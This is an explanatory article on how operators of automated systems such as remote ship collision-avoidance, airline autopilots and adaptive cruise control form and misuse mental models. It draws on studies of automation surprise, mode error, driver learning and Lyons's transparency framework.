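# Operators' mental models of automated systems, and whether transparency improves them

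## What supervising an automated system requires a person to know

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an *operator* is a person who supervises an automated system and may have to correct it or take over from it. Examples include airline pilots, ships' officers, reactor crews, drivers of partly automated cars and controllers of uncrewed aircraft. Operators act on a *mental model*, which is their set of beliefs about what the system is for, what it is doing and how it decides. Some of these beliefs are wrong, and operators act on them as readily as on the correct ones. Designers have tried to improve mental models through *transparency*, which usually means showing the operator the automation's goals, activity, reasoning or expected results. Researchers disagree about how much this helps and which operators it helps.

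### An unexpected turn at sea

Shipping companies want vessels that can avoid collisions without a navigator on board. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes the control centres ashore from which officers would watch over such ships and step in when necessary. Suppose an officer in one of these centres sees another vessel approaching, almost dead ahead but slightly to the left. She takes it for a crossing encounter, in which the collision regulations require the other vessel to give way and her own ship to *stand on*, or hold its course and speed. Instead, her ship's collision-avoidance system starts a 12-degree turn to starboard, and she has a few minutes at most to decide whether to stop it.

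What does she need to know? Van de Merwe and colleagues designed trial displays for this kind of supervision, and the information on them makes a fair list:

- how far the ship will turn, at what speed, and what it will do afterwards (their radar picture draws the planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each);
- whether the system is treating its own ship as the one that gives way or the one that stands on;
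- which other vessel it has marked as the collision risk, and whether it has classed the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking;
- how much room there is to manoeuvre, given buoys, land and other traffic;
- whether the sensors are working and have picked up every vessel nearby.

The list came from a study of the navigator's task in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024). The study drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that a screen showing everything on the list at once would overload an officer, so she should not necessarily see all of it all the time.

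If the explanation lies in the third item, the system has classed the encounter as head-on, which calls for both ships to turn to starboard. The regulations require a navigator who is unsure whether a meeting is head-on to assume that it is, so the turn is sound and the officer should leave it alone. But a false radar echo could have produced the same turn, in which case she might have been right to step in, and she can't tell the two cases apart from the ship's movement alone.

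### Stored knowledge and current awareness

The officer's job is an instance of *supervisory control*. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) follow the engineer Thomas Sheridan in describing a supervisor as someone who commands the system, monitors whether it performs as required, and identifies and corrects behaviour that departs from the specification. They divide the knowledge needed for this into two kinds. Explicit knowledge comes from the display at a given moment. Mental-model knowledge is "in the head", and they treat it as a collection of inferences that the operator can make about the system. For example, a driver who reads 40 miles per hour on the speedometer and has just passed a 25 sign knows both facts explicitly. She uses her mental model to infer from them that she risks a speeding ticket.

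*Situation awareness* is the product of the two. The standard definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. On the ship, the officer perceives that the heading is changing, comprehends that the system is giving way to the vessel ahead, and projects that the two ships will pass port to port and that hers will then return to its track.

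The officer needs a mental model of the system to get from the first level of awareness, seeing what is happening, to the other two, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The model is stored knowledge that she keeps from one watch to the next. Awareness combines that knowledge with current data and is out of date within minutes. An officer who knows the system thoroughly has no awareness of the traffic when she first sits down at the screen. A colleague who has watched the screen for an hour, but does not know that the system sorts encounters into types, sees the turn but cannot say what it is for or what will follow it.

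Moses and Shamo also formally define what a person can learn from a display. They describe the situation at any instant as a triple (*s*ₑ, *s*ₕ, *s*ₐ): the states of the environment, the human and the automation. The human's state, *s*ₕ, contains all the information available to her. She can tell two situations apart exactly when *s*ₕ differs between them, so she knows something only if it is true in every possible situation with the same *s*ₕ. Their example is the warning light for low brake fluid. If the light can fail, a driver who sees it unlit cannot tell whether there is enough fluid or the light is broken. Similarly, an officer looking at an empty patch of radar screen cannot tell whether the area is clear or the radar is not working, unless something else, such as a sensor status line, would look different if the radar had failed.

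No operator can know everything that a complex system might do, and Moses and Shamo require only that her knowledge meet two conditions. It must be *sound*, meaning that what she is said to know and infer is true, and *adequate*, meaning that she can always recognise when the system is behaving outside its specification. They also cap the number of inferences she may make at one moment, because people under time pressure cannot follow long chains of reasoning. Adequacy is a demanding standard, which the officer meets only if she can tell the correct turn from the one caused by a false echo. Real mental models often fall short of soundness too, since, as Moses and Shamo acknowledge, experience with a system can add false beliefs to what an operator learned in training.

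### Workload, trust and two kinds of transparency

*Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking operators for ratings, recording physiological signals, or adding a second task and seeing how well operators perform that task. Information that improves awareness may also raise workload, because reading a display takes effort. The added workload matters most when several things go wrong at once.

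*Trust* is an attitude towards the automation, whereas *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its output or leaving a task to it. An officer who distrusts a ship's collision-avoidance system may still leave the steering to it because she has three other ships to watch, while one who trusts it may steer by hand because her employer requires regular practice. Trust also has many bases unrelated to what a display discloses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that operators understand the automation.

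The same report distinguishes two nearly opposite senses of "transparency". In the *seeing-into* sense, which human factors researchers use, the operator can observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. In the *seeing-through* sense, common in teleoperation and computer network design, a transparent technology is so well designed that its user does not notice it and seems to deal directly with the task. A seeing-into collision-avoidance system would label the approaching vessel "head-on" and draw the planned track, while a seeing-through system would adjust the course without drawing the officer's attention to itself. Skraaning and colleagues would like to rename the first sense "apparency", a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank, though they use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their report. Without a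 qualifier, "transparency" in this field nearly always means seeing-into.

### Why the problem grows with automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck, makes the classic argument that the supervisor's burden does not shrink as the machine takes over more of the work. Its author, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, but designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

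An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that because physical skills fade without use, a former expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a novice again. If the process starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own poor control. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already failed when he takes over.

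Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. She reported a worry that the plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time.

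Monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can detect problems automatically, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

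Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator may have no sound way to judge a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only ask whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply, and Bainbridge concluded that he "has been given an impossible task". This is probably too strong for the ship, where the turn takes minutes and the officer can judge it against the collision regulations. It fits much better where the automation acts within seconds or optimises over quantities nobody could work through by hand.

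She wrote that knowing how a complex process should behave "requires either special training or special displays", and she saw difficulties with each. If an operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that he can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. He may learn little about the process from a display that suits the task so well that he takes it in without thinking. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

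Barry Strauch, a retired US National Transportation Safety Board staff member, reviewed the accidents and research of the decades after Bainbridge's work. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), he judged that the problems Bainbridge had raised remained open.

Her paper is mostly argument, supported by a handful of studies. Later experiments quantified part of that argument. A meta-analysis pooled eighteen of them, from fields such as process control, aviation and the supervision of uncrewed aircraft. Each compared at least two *degrees of automation* on the same task. Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when automation reaches a later stage or does more within a stage, for instance by acting unless the operator objects instead of only offering options.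 A ship's system that recommends a turn has a higher degree than one that only marks the dangerous vessel, and a system that makes the turn itself has a higher degree still.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by which differences were statistically significant. They then correlated the degree of automation with each outcome using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rank orders on a scale from −1 to +1.

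| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance and somewhat lower workload in routine operation, but with worse performance when the automation failed. The evidence is strongest for the gain in routine performance. It is weaker for the loss of awareness, which five experiments found, while four found no difference and two found the opposite. Some measures of awareness were also indirect, because the analysts counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness.

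The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information for the operator with automation that chooses the action. In these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six tested a return to manual control, so the correlation is weak evidence of how steep the trade-off is. Its direction fits Bainbridge's account, because an operator who still chooses the action has to keep thinking about the process.

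Most of the experiments used students, and the automation broke down completely, so people had to do the job by hand. The officer's system, however, is still running and may or may not be wrong. The pooled results also provide little evidence about Bainbridge's two remedies. None of the 18 experiments trained people by exposing them to automation failures beforehand. The analysts found no effect of better displays, but with so few experiments they did not conclude that displays do not help.

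That leaves three answers to the officer's problem. The first is to show operators the automation's reasoning, since they can hardly judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The second is to show them less, because each item on the screen takes attention and reliable automation might work better unnoticed. The third is to teach them beforehand how the system decides, on the view that a display of its reasoning means little to someone who has never learned to read it.

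## How operators form a mental model, and how it goes wrong

Operators usually hold beliefs about a system before they first use it. For example, a driver buys her first car with *adaptive cruise control*, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind any vehicle ahead. She has used ordinary cruise control for years and expects the new system to be much the same. The salesman shows her the buttons, the owner's manual lists situations that the sensors cannot handle, and a friend with the same car assures her that it brakes for everything. Once she starts driving, she also sees how the car behaves.

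The cognitive scientist Donald Norman pointed out that designers can communicate with users only through the *system image*, the finished product and whatever it shows about how it works. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* compares the system image to a text, which is open to interpretation, so two drivers can form different models from the same dashboard.

### Where the beliefs come from

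A driver new to adaptive cruise control can form a usable mental model on the first day by comparing it to ordinary cruise control. The comparison misleads her wherever the new system does something the old one didn't. Ordinary cruise control does not detect other vehicles, so her experience with it gives her no reason to suspect that the new system might miss a motorcycle.

Pilots get far more instruction than drivers do. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots where they had learned about aircraft automation. The pilots mostly credited airline training, the airline's materials and their flying experience. First officers credited other pilots and their earliest training more than captains did, possibly because training aircraft now carry more automation. Instruction can also be incomplete. The first Boeing 737 MAX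 manuals left out the software involved in the aircraft's two fatal accidents.

Many drivers prefer to learn by trial and error, according to surveys cited in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022). In focus groups the paper also cites, several owners said that experimenting with the system and meeting situations it could not handle had helped them most.

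An operator learns from a system's error only if she notices it and finds the right cause. On a bend, adaptive cruise control can mistake a lorry in the next lane for a vehicle ahead and slow the car. A driver who does not know this may blame a dirty sensor and keep her old model. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) borrow the term *knowledge shields* for the arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding. They add that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which would give the driver little reason to look further.

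With experience, operators learn more than how a system works. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works. A field study of eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control room, led them to revise that definition. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* lists the four components of the new one: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions. In a conversation on Farnam Street, Klein described the last component as anticipating the confusion of the people one will work with.

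The officer supervising ships from the shore could fill in all four cells of the matrix. She knows that the collision-avoidance system sorts encounters into types, and that a false radar echo can make it turn unnecessarily. If she suspects an echo, she might compare the radar with a second sensor before stepping in. She might also expect a new colleague to mistake a planned turn for a fault. The matrix is based on only eight operators from one industry, so it is more useful as a list of things to ask operators about than as evidence of what most of them know. It does show how much a manual can omit if it describes only normal operation.

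Norman had observed a wide variety of people at a variety of tasks, and in 1983 he set out what their mental models had in common:

- Models are incomplete. The driver may know how to set the gap and have no idea what the sensor can detect.
- People have trouble "running" a model, which means working through it in their heads to predict what will happen. Moses and Shamo's cap on the number of inferences an operator may make at one moment allows for a similar weakness.
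- Models are unstable. People forget details, especially of systems or functions that they have not used for some time.
- Models have no firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. Someone who drives two cars may expect one of them to do what only the other can.
- Models are "unscientific". People keep up superstitious habits that they know to be unnecessary, because the habits cost little effort and save thought. Pressing a calculator's clear key several times before each sum is a habit of this kind.
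- Models are parsimonious. People often take extra physical steps to avoid mental planning, and they favour simple rules. A driver might switch the system off whenever it rains because that is easier than learning which conditions defeat the sensor.

These are one researcher's generalisations, and they say nothing about how common or how serious each weakness is among trained operators.

### Automation surprise in the cockpit

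An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that inadequate or mistaken mental models can cause such surprises. Other causes include undetected sensor failures and displays that show too little of what the aircraft is doing. Most surprises are a nuisance, but Mauro and colleagues cite evidence, including a 2014 analysis by Lance Sherry and Mauro, that some have contributed to fatal airline accidents.

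To find out what pilots' models contained, Mauro and colleagues gave each pilot three of five descriptions of events in which a correctly working autoflight system had surprised the crew, and asked why each event had happened. Of the 202 pilots who completed the questionnaire, 178 gave answers clear and complete enough to use. The researchers accepted an explanation if it named an accurate cause, even if it didn't describe how that cause produced the event.

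| Event | What explains it | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway | The turn was too sharp for the limits within which the autopilot banks | 83% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the earlier altitude | 49% |
| The aircraft flies straight ahead after take-off although the pilot has selected a turn | The autopilot does not follow a selected heading until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
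| The aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | The change of runway left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| The aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | The flight computer's calculations, which the pilot cannot see, depend on position, speed and energy | 21% |

(The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots, not the percentages.) Some pilots gave both good and bad explanations. Counting everyone who gave at least one acceptable explanation raises the figure for the descent to only 39%.

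The ranking is what one would expect if pilots reason by analogy with flying by hand. A pilot flying by hand will also overshoot the beam if they approach it too fast and at too sharp an angle, so the autopilot's difficulty is familiar. Nothing in manual flight resembles an altitude capture or a ban on early turns, and about half the pilots could explain these. The last two events depend on how the flight computer stores and uses data, which a pilot cannot easily discover from the cockpit. Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. That is plausible, but it rests on five events, and the discussion of the results includes no separate measure of complexity.

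The captains had spent an average of 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers 2,080, but rank, flying hours and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict who could explain the events. Pilots who considered the flight computer more predictable gave better explanations, though this may mean that people find a system predictable once they understand it.

The questionnaire is a limited test of what pilots do in the air, because it asked about events that might not apply to the aircraft a pilot was currently flying, and the pilots had no instruments to consult. It tested stored knowledge, and the pilots had evidently gained little of that from thousands of hours in the cockpit.

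The altitude event is an example of *mode error*, in which an operator makes an input that suits one mode of a system while the system is in another. Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 10,000 feet and the pilot dials in that altitude. As the aircraft passes 9,500 feet, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode for capturing the target altitude, and ACQ, for "acquire", flashes on the display. The controller now wants the flight at 9,000 feet. The pilot turns the dial to 9,000, expecting it to work as it did the first time, but the autopilot does not respond to new settings in this mode and the aircraft keeps climbing.

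The error is easier to make because the height at which capture begins varies from flight to flight with the aircraft's energy, and the crew cannot set it. A pilot who has changed the altitude late in a climb several times without trouble may conclude that the dial always works.

A pilot might turn that dial because he doesn't know that the autopilot ignores new settings during a capture, or because he knows this but missed the flashing letters while talking to the controller. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes these cases. The pilot, like the ship's officer, has to keep filling in his stored model with current information, which means looking in the right place, paying attention and interpreting what he sees correctly. Mauro attributes inadequate stored models to training, and failures to fill in a sound model to problems of attention and interpretation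 in flight.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A brighter ACQ light would help a distracted pilot but would do little for one who has never learned what capture mode does, because he could see the light and still turn the dial. About half the pilots could not give a consistently sound explanation even though they had all the information they needed from the display. The questionnaire's description of the event included the flashing letters, so missing them cannot account for the wrong answers.

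Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know, for each mode, what the automation is controlling (such as pitch or thrust), which data it is using, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. They do not think that pilots need to know the underlying engineering.

### What months of driving teach

The pilots answered their questionnaire once, but studies have followed drivers from their first encounter with a system and show how their mental models change with use.

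Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published the best-known of these in 2013, and Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes it in more detail. They divided 51 drivers into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out problems the drivers would meet, and one warned of additional problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the same system in a simulator, driving the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times within six weeks.

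Using the system brought the beliefs of drivers who had read the idealised or over-critical description closer to those of the correctly informed group. However, trust fell steadily among drivers who had read the idealised description and did not recover, while it grew in the other two groups, even though all three met the same problems on the road.

The researchers also tested whether drivers used their mental models while driving by giving everyone a continuous visual task at the wheel. They reasoned that a driver who expected trouble would spend less time on the task. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on it when they met a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. Drivers given the over-critical description began to forget the extra problems, and their awareness of the corresponding situations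 had already dropped by the second drive.

That forgetting did no harm in the simulator, where the extra problems never happened. But a driver cannot tell from an uneventful trip whether a warning was false or merely concerned something rare. The second study in Beggiato's thesis, published separately by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues as *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same forgetting on real roads. Fifteen drivers new to the system read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. The manual described real limits, but the ones the drivers did not encounter still tended to drop out of their mental models.

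Learning in the road study followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional change. Performance therefore changed by the same proportion between the first and second sessions as between the fifth and tenth. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth session, or about 185 kilometres and three and a half hours of driving. A driver therefore feels comfortable with the system well before she has met its rarer failures. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically, for instance on the car's display. Bainbridge had made a similar point about process plants, where operators forget knowledge they do not use.

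Carney and colleagues found a less encouraging result from ordinary ownership. They recruited people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. Thirty-seven of them answered the same 23 questions, eight about what the system does and 15 about its limits, six times over 24 weeks. Their average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, a change that could well be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their confidence in their answers rose from 70.6% to 84.1%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

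Owners scored about 90% on the system's functions from the beginning, so nearly all the room for improvement was in their knowledge of its limits. Their score on limits rose from 57.5% at the start to 65.9% at the end. Twelve of the 15 questions about limits were true-or-false, so someone who guessed at those and left the other three blank would average 40%.

Averages hide how much the owners differed. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their final scores and confidence:

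| Group | Owners | Final score | Change in score (points) | Final confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Strong model, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Weak model, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Weak model, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The largest group is worrying because its 12 owners knew slightly less after six months than at the start, yet were nearly as sure of themselves as the best-informed drivers. Some of the changes in score may be due to chance, because sorting people by their final results tends to put those who happened to do well on the last test into the strong groups. The sorting is less likely to explain the 12 owners' confidence. Uneventful driving seems to have reassured them without teaching them much about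 the system's limits.

Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in a simulator where adaptive cruise control failed to respond to a motorcycle, a work zone and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. Their scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered. Carney and colleagues also combined their results with those of an earlier experiment, reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*. Researchers in that experiment had selected and trained drivers to have either strong or weak models. In the combined data, drivers with higher scores reacted faster in all three events. The wider range of knowledge may have revealed a real relationship, but the groups also differed in how researchers had chosen and prepared them, which could explain some of the difference in reaction times.

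The comparison also suggests what drivers learn from ownership. When the car ahead drifted towards the shoulder, owners reacted about as quickly as drivers with strong models and faster than those with weak ones, but they reacted to the motorcycle more slowly than the strong group. Perhaps most owners had followed a drifting car in the previous six months and few had come up behind a slow motorcycle, which would fit Beggiato's finding about limits that drivers never encounter.

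All of this learning depends on the system behaving consistently from week to week. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, explain why that is a poor assumption for large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The same request can produce different answers, and an update can change a model's responses without the provider saying what it altered. Analogy is risky too, because a system's use of natural language can lead people to credit it with human qualities. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment, but it cites studies in which people held mistaken beliefs about how model-generated text differs from human writing. A user of such a system may learn less from experience than a driver does, because last month's observations may no longer apply.

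### Finding out what an operator believes

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. They infer it from what people say, draw, predict or do, and each method leaves something out.

Questionnaires like the one Carney and colleagues used are easy to give and score, but they cover only the beliefs that the researcher thought to ask about. If a driver believes that the car reads traffic lights, a questionnaire about motorcycles and bends will not reveal it. True-or-false questions also reward guessing, which is one reason to collect confidence ratings with the answers.

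In a *prediction test*, the researcher describes a situation and asks what the system will do. This comes closer to what a supervisor does at work, and Hoffman and colleagues consider it a quick way to learn about someone's mental model. The result depends heavily on which cases the researcher chooses. A person can also predict correctly for the wrong reason, as when a driver expects the car to slow on a bend because she thinks it can see the curve. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking people how confident they are in their prediction and why they made it, though someone then has to analyse the open-ended answers.

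Other researchers ask people to sort cards or rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. A procedure such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network by keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of other links connects them more closely. Researchers can then compare a novice's network with an expert's. Such networks show which ideas a person groups together but contain little about events and processes. A pilot might link "altitude dial" closely with "capture mode" whether he believes the dial works in that mode or knows it does not.

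Interviews and thinking aloud during a task can bring out that difference, but they produce a lot of material that takes a long time to transcribe and analyse, and an interview's results depend on the interviewer's skill. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an explanation into propositions, which a researcher can count and compare with an expert's. Their sample explanation of cruise control contains six, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Counting how many of the six a driver mentions gives an idea of how complete her model is, but the researcher must also count her false beliefs to judge whether it is sound.

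Asking people about their mental models can also change those models. Hoffman and colleagues note from research on learning that explaining something aloud improves a person's understanding of it. In the study by Carney and colleagues, car owners answered the same questions six times and reported every week on anything the car had done that they did not understand. They may have learned more than owners who are not questioned, and the study had no group that took the test only at the beginning and end.

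Methods of assessing mental models do not always agree. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. They also cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore advise using more than one method, and checking whether good performance goes with a good model before treating one as a measure of the other. Without such a check, an experiment in which operators make better decisions with a new display does not establish that they understand the automation better.

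## Knowing what a system is for and knowing how it decides

The new car owners Carney and colleagues followed knew what adaptive cruise control does much better than they knew its limits. A single score for "understanding" would hide that gap. Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, proposed a way to divide up what an operator should know that separates what a system is for from how it reaches decisions.

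In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) wrote that researchers had used "transparency" too narrowly. Some used it to mean explaining a robot's unexpected behaviour, and others to mean telling users how reliable a system was or why it made errors. He cited a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people used an imperfect automated aid to find a target in pictures of woodland. Their trust fluctuated after the aid made errors but recovered faster when they had extra information about why it had failed. Lyons accepted that such information helps but argued that operators also need several other kinds.

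### Lyons's six models

Lyons uses "robot" for any system that has to act by itself in a changing and uncertain environment, including a ship's collision-avoidance software. He uses "model" both for a body of information that the system should convey and for the operator's knowledge of that information. Four of his six models describe the system and its surroundings.

The *intentional model* covers why the robot exists and the broad rules it follows in dealing with people. A robot's appearance can hint at its purpose, as with a cleaning robot designed to look like a maid, but software inside a car gives no such hint. Lyons also wants the operator to know the robot's priorities and its rules of conduct, which he compares to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. If the robot can override a human instruction, the operator should know when and why it would do so.

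The *task model* covers the robot's current goal, progress and errors, and how reliable it is in the present conditions. Suppose a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who thinks it should be flying back to base will suspect a fault.

The *analytical model* covers the principles by which the robot turns data into decisions. The *environment model* covers terrain, weather, hostile forces and time limits. If the robot has climbed to avoid hostile forces and its sensors work less well at that height, the operator should know both so that she can rely less on what it finds.

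The other two models concern the robot's human partner. The *teamwork model* sets out who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The *human-state model* covers the partner's workload, emotions and fatigue, so that a robot working with an overloaded operator might recommend taking on more of the task itself. Lyons proposed all six models but reported no experiment on them.

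### Why the analytical model matters

To illustrate the analytical model, Lyons imagines a robot that locates possible emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from sensors on the ground. The operator knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors. If she also knows that the robot uses them, she can take more manual control of its navigation.

Lyons gives this example only a few sentences, but we can infer what would happen without the analytical model. The operator knows from the intentional model that the robot exists to find emergencies. She sees it fly to a place it has marked as an emergency, so it appears to be doing its job. From the task model, she correctly learns that it is travelling to the search location, and she sees no error message because the robot has detected no fault. She has vital information that the robot lacks, but she can use it only if she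 knows that the robot's decision depends on those sensors.

Even then, she knows which source to doubt but not whether this particular zone is wrong, because the satellite images alone might have been enough to mark it. To judge that, she would need to know how much weight the system gives the ground sensors, or to see the readings behind this decision. An analytical model is general knowledge of how a system decides, which Lyons expected operators to gain largely through training, and it does not include the data behind a particular decision.

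### The ship's turn with half the knowledge

When the ship starts a 12-degree turn to starboard to avoid a vessel almost dead ahead, the officer ashore needs to know both what the system is for and how it decides. The details that follow are invented, but a real system would need something like them.

Suppose the operator learns from a briefing on purpose that the system is meant to prevent collisions with other vessels while obeying the collision regulations. It acts without needing permission, and it blocks any order that would bring another vessel dangerously close. From a separate briefing on method, she learns that the system tracks vessels by radar and compares the echoes with the positions that many ships broadcast by radio. It predicts how close each vessel will pass, then sorts the dangerous encounters into types by bearing and heading. It counts an oncoming vessel within a few degrees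 of the bow as head-on. It can also turn the ship to avoid the source of an echo with no matching broadcast, since some small boats do not broadcast.

Now compare an officer who attended only the briefing on purpose with one who attended only the briefing on method.

| Event | Officer who knows only the purpose | Officer who knows only the method |
|---|---|---|
| The system classes a vessel almost dead ahead as head-on, and the ship turns | Thinks the vessel is crossing, so the turn seems to break the regulations, and she may stop it | Knows where the system draws the line between head-on and crossing, and checks how it has classed the vessel |
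| A false radar echo sets off the same turn | Assumes that the ship is avoiding something real | Knows that an echo alone can set off a turn, and looks for a second sensor to confirm it |
| The ship does not carry out her order to turn to port | Knows that the system blocks dangerous orders, and looks for a vessel to port | May think that the control link has failed, and switch to manual steering |
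| The ship turns away from a drifting lifeboat | Knows that nobody designed the system for rescues, and takes over | Can trace the turn to the avoidance rule, but may wait for a rescue routine that does not exist |

The officer who knows only what the system is for may stop a turn when it is sound, or allow the same turn when it is not. Knowing the purpose gives her a standard, so she would notice if the ship turned towards another vessel or the system did a job it wasn't built for. It does not help her with the false echo, because the system seems to be working correctly when it fails.

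The officer who knows only how the system decides can work out where a decision might have gone wrong, but she has no standard for judging whether the result is what anyone wanted. She also still needs the screen, because knowing that a false echo can cause a turn does not tell her whether one caused this turn.

The division between the two briefings depends partly on the level of detail. Obeying the collision regulations is a broad rule, so Lyons would put it in the intentional model, although it is also part of how the system decides. If the engineers had mentioned the check that blocks dangerous orders, the officer who knows only the method would have understood why the ship ignored her.

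### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word "intentional" for something else. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do:

- From the *physical stance*, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopelessly laborious for a chess move, but easy when someone has left the computer unplugged.
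- From the *design stance*, one works from how the machine is designed and assumes that each part does its job. The prediction fails if a part breaks down.
- From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the design is also as good as it could be. One treats the computer as having goals and information, and asks which move would be most rational given both. The prediction fails if a part breaks down, and also if the design has a weakness.

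Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent did better to take the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational player. He claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer gave useful predictions, not that it really had them. The same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

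An officer who took Dennett's intentional stance would reason that the ship will turn because its system "wants" to avoid a collision and "believes" that a vessel lies ahead. Lyons's intentional model instead consists of facts about what designers built the system to do and which broad rules they gave it. Those facts belong to Dennett's design stance, as do the facts in Lyons's analytical model. Dennett observed that one can describe a design at several levels, from strategy generators down to transistors, and Lyons's two models describe the system's design at different levels of detail.

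The officer can still use the intentional stance when there is a false echo, because Dennett allows for misinformation when he asks what would be rational. But she would have to know that the system had received a false echo, which requires knowing where its information comes from, and that knowledge is part of the analytical model. If the designers had drawn the boundary between head-on and crossing encounters badly, assuming an optimal design would lead her to the wrong prediction. Knowing the actual boundary would prevent that error.

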